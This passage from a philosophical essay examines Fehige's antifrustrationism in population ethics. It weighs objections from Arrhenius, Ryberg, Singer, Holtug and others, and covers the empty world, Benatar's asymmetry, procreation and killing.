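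Arrhenius's complaint that Fehige's principle is "deeply incomplete" is therefore a strong one, and it applies even when the number of people is fixed. Suppose that in a group of ten, either one person has 100 frustrated wishes or two people have one each. The principle does not rank these outcomes either. A principle this incomplete gives doctors and governments too little guidance to make decisions.

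Fehige intended his principle to be combined with a further rule. He writes that, for choices that do not affect who exists, it can be plugged into "practically every social welfare function", meaning nearly any rule for weighing some people's interests against others'. Anyone who uses the principle still has to choose which rule to add.

She might give absolute priority to whoever is worst off. D is then better than C, since nobody in D has more than one frustrated wish. But this rule also implies that it is better for a million people to have 99 frustrated wishes each than for one person to have 100. A milder rule gives extra weight to frustrations that fall on the same person, for instance by squaring each person's number of frustrated wishes. C then scores 100,000 and D only 10,000, so D is better. If D had more than 100,000 people, however, C would be better again. Any rule that gives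 a small frustration some fixed weight and adds these weights without limit faces the same problem once the population is large enough.

Clark Wolf's theory suggests a way to avoid this problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists his "Person-Affecting Utilitarianism and Population Policy" (1997) among the critiques of antifrustrationism. According to Knutsson, Wolf ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain and uses other principles only to decide between outcomes with equal misery. Fehige, by contrast, counts every frustration. If one unmet wish in an otherwise splendid life is not misery, then D contains no misery and is better than C, however many people live in D. A defender of antifrustrationism who borrows this idea has to say where misery begins and why a frustration just short of it should count for so much less. She also gives up some of the simplicity of the original view,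 on which a frustrated wish is bad just because it is frustrated.

### Can a life be good at all?

Arrhenius questions what Fehige takes a good life to be. On one reading, the best lives are neutral and all others are bad, so no life has positive welfare. Jesper Ryberg reads Fehige this way, and in "Is the Repugnant Conclusion Repugnant?" (1996) he objects that it is very implausible to deny that there could be lives worth living. Ryberg himself thinks that a life barely worth living may not be much different from a normal privileged one, so he puts ordinary lives only slightly above zero, while Fehige, on this reading, puts them below it. The difference may be small for one person, but it determines whether a population of billions is very good or very bad.

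On this reading, the claim that antifrustrationism avoids the Repugnant Conclusion is also odd. Parfit's formulation is about any population "with a very high quality of life". If no such population is possible, the statement is vacuously true, and Fehige has not avoided it. This seems to me a point about wording. People find it repugnant to judge that Z is better than A, and antifrustrationists do not judge this.

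On the other reading, lives can have positive welfare, but that welfare does not make a population better. Arrhenius finds support for this reading in Fehige's remarks about lives that are "very very happy". Antifrustrationism would then resemble a critical-level theory, on which a new life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some positive level. Fehige's level would be as high as possible, and each life would fall short of it by an amount that depends only on its frustrations. Fehige would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion in a substantial sense, but would have to accept what Arrhenius calls the Reversed Repugnant Conclusion, that a population of excellent lives can be worse than no population.

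The Stanford Encyclopedia entry makes both objections. It classes Fehige with those who revise the notion of a life worth living, and adds that on his view a year with every preference satisfied has the same welfare as a century like that, and more than a century with one preference frustrated. The entry is not an independent verdict, because Arrhenius and Ryberg wrote it with Torbjörn Tännsjö, who accepts Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. Sven Danielsson, who supervised Arrhenius's dissertation, titled his 1996 contribution "Between the Repugnant and the Gloomy? Some Preferentialisms". He presumably thought that a preference-based theory seems to lead either to the Repugnant Conclusion or to a view like Fehige's, and was asking whether there is a position between them.

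### Comparing repugnant conclusions

Defenders reply that other theories have implications at least as bad, and much of their evidence comes from Arrhenius himself. He proved that no theory of population can satisfy a certain set of conditions that all look hard to deny, so the fact that Fehige's theory violates one of them is not by itself a strong objection.

Under a critical-level theory with the level set at ten, each life in Z scores 1 − 10 = −9, and each life in C scores −100 − 10 = −110. The totals are −9,000 for Z and −1,100 for C, so the theory ranks ten wretched lives above a thousand barely worth living. Average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by average welfare, gives a similar result when people are added to a prosperous world. If a thousand people have a welfare of 95 each, adding the ten people of C lowers the average to about 93, while adding the thousand people of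 Z lowers it to 48. The total view implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

Knutsson thinks this last implication is much more serious than the Repugnant Conclusion, and that introductions to population ethics often leave it out. He also argues that Arrhenius's proofs are not a problem for anyone who denies that positive welfare exists. He says four of the six theorems assume that extra welfare for people who are already well off can make up for another person's negative welfare, and the other two compare high with low positive welfare. An antifrustrationist can consistently give this reply, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks some lives are good.

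People also disagree about how much credit a theory deserves for avoiding Parfit's conclusion. *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary for population ethics* reports a joint article in the journal *Utilitas* in which 29 economists and philosophers denied that an adequate theory must avoid it. If they are right, the comparison between A and Z supports Fehige's view less strongly than it first appears to, although the case with added misery still supports it.

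The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) contains a reply to the objection from "near-perfect paradise vs. small hell", which is another name for the choice between D and C. Defenders use a counterexample from Magnus Vinding, which Knutsson cites as "Creating Hell to Please the Blissful". Suppose we could grant the people in D their last wish, but only by creating the ten people of C. On the total view we should do so, because the 10,000 people in D would gain two points each, or 20,000 in total, while the ten new lives would together subtract 1,000.

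But someone who minimises total frustration has to agree, because the change removes 10,000 frustrations and creates 1,000. So only antifrustrationists who deny that small frustrations can add up to outweigh misery can use this counterexample against the total view. They are also the ones who can say that D is better than C.

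## A nearly perfect life and the empty world

Imagine that Nora has a million satisfied wishes and one frustrated wish. She has good friends, work she loves and a long, healthy life, but clouds hid the one meteor shower she wanted to watch. Antifrustrationism implies that, other things being equal, it would have been better if Nora had never existed.

To see why, suppose the sky had been clear, so that Nora had no frustrated wishes. Since extra satisfied wishes make no difference, we can remove hers one at a time until none are left, so this flawless life is exactly as good as no life. Her actual life, with the clouds, contains a frustrated wish, which makes it worse than the flawless one and therefore worse than no life. This would still be true if she had a billion satisfied wishes instead of a million.

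In a passage that Knutsson quotes, Fehige answers the worry that his view lets one small disappointment turn a splendid life into a bad thing. He says the flawless life was neutral to begin with, so one frustration is only "one tiny departure from neutrality towards badness". He compares the flawless life to a barrel of water filled to the rim. Taking out one glass leaves the barrel a little less full than it could be.

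The barrel makes the ranking easier to understand and shows that it places Nora's life only slightly below nothing. But the comparison depends on the assumption that a life without frustration is as good as anything can be. Someone who thinks that lives start out empty and fill up with good things will say that Nora's barrel is almost full, and that a full barrel is much better than an empty one. To answer this, Fehige has to rely on his earlier arguments about extra wishes. The most convincing of those was about a tree that Mara never thinks of, whereas Nora enjoys much of what she gets.

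The same reasoning applies to whole worlds. A world without preferences contains no frustration. Any other world is equally good if none of its preferences are frustrated, and worse if some are. Fehige accepts that "nothing can be better than an empty world". By "empty" he means empty of preferences, so the world may contain mountains and oceans but no animals that want things. Karlsen (2013), in *Is God Our Benefactor?*, reports that Fehige assigns the same maximum to a person whose preferences are all satisfied, to a stone, and to someone who never exists. Karlsen uses this to argue that a benevolent God would have created no sentient beings, since creating them could not have benefited them.

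Knutsson finds the idea that people do not make a universe morally better in Narveson's 1967 article, which many regard as the beginning of modern population ethics. Narveson allowed that we might prefer a universe with people in it, but denied that this was a moral preference. Robert Huseby, who thinks what matters is that everyone has enough, also counts the empty world among the best possible worlds. He does not find this very troubling, because it follows from a view of welfare that he considers plausible. His attitude is reasonable if there are strong independent grounds for that view, but otherwise its implication about the empty world is a reason to reconsider it.

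### Having children

Fehige's ranking holds when other things are equal, which they hardly ever are when people have children. Parents often want a child very much, and grandparents, siblings and neighbours may want one too. A child may satisfy these wishes. In Karlsen's example, a newly coveted painting may likewise satisfy an older desire for a beautiful living room.

The wishes of parents and others count, but they may not outweigh the child's frustrations. Suppose a couple's desire for a child has a combined strength of 400, and the child's frustrations over a lifetime would add up to 1,000. If we add up frustrations, it is better that the couple remain childless, because the total is then 400 instead of 1,000. Having the child would be better only if it prevented frustrations in other people with a combined strength of more than 600. The Pareto principle alone gives no ranking, because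 the parents are better off with the child and the child is worse off than if it had never existed.

On Fehige's view, a couple who are going to have a child anyway must take its future wishes fully into account. He calls it a "grotesque view" that a person's future preferences do not count. A pregnant woman therefore has the usual reasons to protect her child's health, but he thinks she had no reason to conceive the child for its own sake.

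Richard Hare argued that we should do for possible people what we are glad others did for us. Most of us are glad that our parents conceived us, so his argument gives us some reason to conceive children who would be glad of it too. An antifrustrationist can reply that a child's gladness would be one more satisfied extra preference, which adds no value. If a couple use contraception, they frustrate nobody's wish to be born, because the child never exists. So when neither they nor anyone else wants the child, contraception leads to the better outcome.

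Many people also want humanity to have a future. If everyone stopped having children, the last generation would lack carers in old age, and much of what people now work for would come to nothing. But these frustrations must be weighed against those of everyone who would otherwise live later. Suppose ending procreation would cause each of the eight billion people alive frustrations with a total strength of 1,000, and each later person would have frustrations with a total strength of 100. The two sums are equal if 80 billion people are still to come. At about 130 million births a year, reaching that number would take roughly six centuries.

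Some generation will presumably be the last whatever we do. Continuing to have children may only postpone that generation's frustrations while adding those of the generations in between. An antifrustrationist who adds up frustrations can therefore defend particular couples' having children more easily than the indefinite continuation of humanity.

She need not conclude that having children is wrong. Pallies argues in *Pessimism and Procreation* that it would often be permissible even if existence made us worse off, roughly because we can often know that future people will approve of having been created. Their approval cannot change Fehige's ranking, but it may affect what parents are allowed to do. If Nora is glad to be alive and understands what her life has been like, it is hard to see how her parents have wronged her.

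Karlsen agrees that antifrustrationism does not by itself forbid having children, but he thinks it does when combined with the principle that we must not treat other people as a means to an end. This inference is hasty because the principle, as Kant stated it, forbids treating people *merely* as a means, and parents who have a child partly for their own sake usually go on to care for the child for its own sake.

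Philosophers disagree about whether leading to antinatalism counts against a theory. Knutsson quotes Frick, who calls this implication "a serious strike against" an idea because most people find antinatalism implausible. Hermann Vetter had already objected in 1969 to the demand that any ethical theory must permit having children. Knutsson agrees with Vetter and says that the mere fact that most people find a position implausible is close to no argument against it. But much of the case for antifrustrationism also rests on what people find plausible about added wishes. Anyone who relies on such judgments about Mara's tree therefore needs a reason to set them aside when considering Nora's life.

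### Benatar's asymmetry

The philosopher David Benatar reaches a similar conclusion in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He compares the pain and pleasure in a life with their absence if the person never exists.

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | present, which is bad | absent, which is good even if nobody enjoys its absence |
| Pleasure | present, which is good | absent, which is not bad because nobody misses it |

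Never existing is better than existing as far as pain is concerned, and Benatar holds that the pleasures of existing give it no advantage over never existing. He compares two people, one who often falls ill but recovers quickly and one who never falls ill. A quick recovery is good for the first person but gives him no advantage over the second, who doesn't need it. Benatar infers that a life of bliss with a single pinprick of pain is worse than never existing.

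This is very close to the verdict on Nora. Both philosophers think that no amount of good can make a life better than never existing, that even a small bad makes it worse than never existing, and that a life with nothing bad in it would be no worse than never existing.

But Benatar says that pleasure is good for the person who has it, and that its absence can be bad for someone who exists and misses out on it. His asymmetry applies only to bringing people into existence. Fehige's ranking also applies to people who already exist, which is why it has awkward implications for the music that Peter teaches Mara to love. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter, could accept Benatar's asymmetry without needing a theory of preferences.

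Each argument also has its own difficulty with people who never exist. Benatar has to explain how the absence of pain can be good when there is nobody for whom it is good. Karlsen defends him by saying that Benatar is comparing states of affairs, not two conditions of the same person. Fehige doesn't need the claim that an absence is good, but he has to say that someone who never exists is as well off as someone whose wishes have all come true.

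Benatar cites antifrustrationism, and Karlsen regards his endorsement of it as one of two crucial steps in Benatar's argument. To the extent that Benatar relies on it, his argument and Fehige's do not support their shared conclusion independently. He also has other support, such as the observation that we feel sorry for people who suffer in distant places but not for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

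### A universe with people in it

In the second edition of *Practical Ethics* (1993), Singer observed that his ledger would leave a small debit for even the best possible life, and so for lives like Nora's. On that view, it would have been better if none of us had been born. He suggested that we might instead think of a life as a long and uncertain journey. Preventing a conception stops the journey before the traveller has made any plans. Killing someone halfway is much worse, because she has put hope and effort into reaching her goals. Near the end, when she has done most of what she could, the loss may be smaller again.

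The journey model fits common opinion about killing and contraception better than the ledger model does, and under it Nora's one disappointment no longer counts against her parents' decision. But its implications for the empty world are unclear. If a good life makes the universe better, we have a reason to create as many as we can, and creating new people might then make up for the lives we cut short. If it doesn't, Singer still has to explain what makes up for the hardships in a life.

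In the third edition (2011), Singer compares a universe without sentient life to one in which billions of people have love, meaningful work, knowledge and art, but also some unsatisfied wishes. On the debit view, the lifeless universe is better. He thinks the inhabited one is better, and concludes that we need some idea of value that goes beyond minimizing debits.

Most people will share his judgment, and it is probably the hardest one for an antifrustrationist to resist. But the second universe may seem better because of its joy, knowledge and love rather than its satisfied preferences. A universe of a billion people who feel nothing and have only wishes like Mara's, about distant objects they never think of, hardly seems better than a lifeless one, even if all the wishes come true. If so, Singer's example counts less against Fehige's ranking of preferences than against his assumption that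 only preferences matter, though this does not help Fehige much, since he holds both.

Defenders can also question what people imagine when they make the comparison. Magnus Vinding, in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, distinguishes existing children having happy futures from creating new interests from nothing. Someone who denies that it is good to create happy people can agree that it is better for existing children to have happy futures than for their interests to be thwarted. When we picture a flourishing universe and then an empty one, we may imagine people losing what they have, although nobody ever lived in Singer's lifeless universe. But many people will still think the lifeless universe is worse after reminding themselves of this.

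### Being glad to exist

Holtug (2001), in *On the value of coming into existence*, challenges the claim that nobody can be better off than someone who never exists. He argues that existing can be better for a person than never existing, so coming into existence can benefit her. One of his examples, as Karlsen reports, is Jeremy, who prefers existing to never existing and has therefore benefited from coming into existence. By the same reasoning, Nora has benefited a great deal.

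An antifrustrationist will answer that Jeremy has this preference only because he exists. It is a satisfied extra preference, and counting it as a gain presupposes orexigenicism. But Holtug could reply that he is using Jeremy's preference to compare the two outcomes, not adding its satisfaction to the good things in Jeremy's life. If what is good for people depends on what they want, it seems strange to disregard how Jeremy ranks the alternatives. On Fehige's account, Nora can know everything about her life, be glad of it, and still be worse off than if she had never existed.

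Karlsen objects that if missing out on existence were a harm, we ought to feel endless grief for the infinitely many people who will never be born. Holtug can deny that every harm calls for grief. Karlsen also objects that we would have a duty to create as many worthwhile lives as possible. This objection is more serious, because such a duty leads back towards the Repugnant Conclusion. Holtug could avoid it by denying that a benefit to a possible person creates a duty to bring her into existence, but he would then have to explain why it doesn't.

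Someone can also reject antifrustrationism and still think it better never to exist. Larock (2009) does so in *Possible preferences and the harm of existence*, a thesis the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among the critiques of Fehige's view. Larock holds that each person has an interest in acquiring new satisfied preferences, and that missing out on one is a harm. According to antinatalism.info's summary, also titled *Possible preferences and the harm of existence*, the best thing for anyone would be an endless series of them. Death deprives everyone of this series, which makes it an infinite harm, while people who never exist have no such interest and lose nothing. Larock therefore concludes that existence is worse than non-existence for every actual person.

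Larock's argument makes it harder to blame Nora's ranking solely on Fehige's neutrality about satisfied wishes. But it also has implausible consequences. Peter would harm Mara every time he failed to give her another satisfied wish about a tree. And if every death is an infinite harm, it is hard to explain why dying at eight is worse than dying at eighty. It seems more natural to say that people who die miss out on further goods, and that missing out on them need not make their lives bad as a whole.

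### Killing

Death frustrates the wish to go on living, but it also prevents later frustrations. Suppose a sleeping man's wish to go on living has a strength of 500, and his wish to carry out his plans has a strength of 300. If he wakes up, he will live another forty years and carry out his plans, but he will also acquire new wishes, and the frustrated ones will have a total strength of 1,000. If we minimise total frustration and nobody else is affected, it is better to kill him painlessly, because that frustrates wishes with a total strength of 800 instead of 1,000.

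In practice, killing him would cause grief and fear, and frustrate the wishes of people who love him. An antifrustrationist can also say that most people wish to live much more strongly than he does. These replies make it less likely that killing ever produces the better outcome, but they do not explain why killing a lonely man with modest ambitions would be wrong.

The Pareto principle alone does not favour killing him, because dying would frustrate some of his wishes and living would frustrate others. Neither outcome is better for him on Fehige's account, so an antifrustrationist who relies only on this principle can't say that letting him live is better either.

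The antifrustrationist might do better to give priority to what the man wants for his life as a whole. If he fully understood the frustrations ahead and would still choose to live, his later disappointments should not outweigh that choice. Nora had no such wish before she existed, so the verdict on her life stays the same. The antifrustrationist could also accept Benatar's distinction between a life worth starting and a life worth continuing. But she could no longer simply add up frustrations, since the man's later wishes would count for less than their strength suggests.

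This protection depends on when a wish to live begins. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that it would be strange for a being to go suddenly from having no interest in continued existence to having a very strong one. If the interest develops gradually, killing would become gradually worse, much as it does on Singer's view of life as a journey. An antifrustrationist would still need another reason to protect a newborn who does not yet want a future, such as the parents' wishes.

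The example of the sleeping man extends to everyone. If a painless catastrophe would prevent enough later frustration, anyone who minimises total frustration must rank it above life continuing. In *The World Destruction Argument* (2021), Knutsson answers a similar objection to negative utilitarianism by arguing that traditional utilitarians face a parallel problem, because their view can require killing everyone and replacing them with beings whose total welfare would be greater.

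Suppose that painlessly killing a thousand people would cost each of them 50 units of future welfare, and that a thousand replacements would have 60 units each. On the total view, the replacement is an improvement of 10,000 units, even if everyone who dies wanted to live. Antifrustrationists do not think the newcomers' satisfied wishes compensate for anything. They may still favour the killings, but only because the killings would prevent frustrations.

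Knutsson's reply is good against someone who rejects antifrustrationism because of killing and then adopts the total view. It has no force against people who think both views are wrong to judge killing by its effect on a total. They may hold that each person has a right not to be killed, regardless of that effect. An antifrustrationist can accept this right too, and say that the painless catastrophe might lead to a better outcome but that nobody may bring it about.

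### Lives that help others

Teo Ajantaival defends a family of views on which the only way to make things better is to reduce what is bad. He argues that on these views a life can still be worth living because of what it does for others. If a nurse has 1,000 units of frustration over her lifetime and prevents 5,000 in her patients, her life makes the world better by 4,000. Antifrustrationists can accept this, since other things are not equal when someone's existence helps other people.

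This gives many people a reason to value their lives that does not depend on how much they enjoy them. It may also give some parents a reason to have a child, although they would have to predict how much good and harm the child would do, and what the child's own children would do.

But the nurse's work is valuable only because her patients already need it. On an island where a hundred people spend their lives helping one another, each might prevent more frustration than he or she suffers, given that the others are there. Still, if any of their wishes remain frustrated, an antifrustrationist must say that, other things being equal, it would have been better if nobody had ever lived there.
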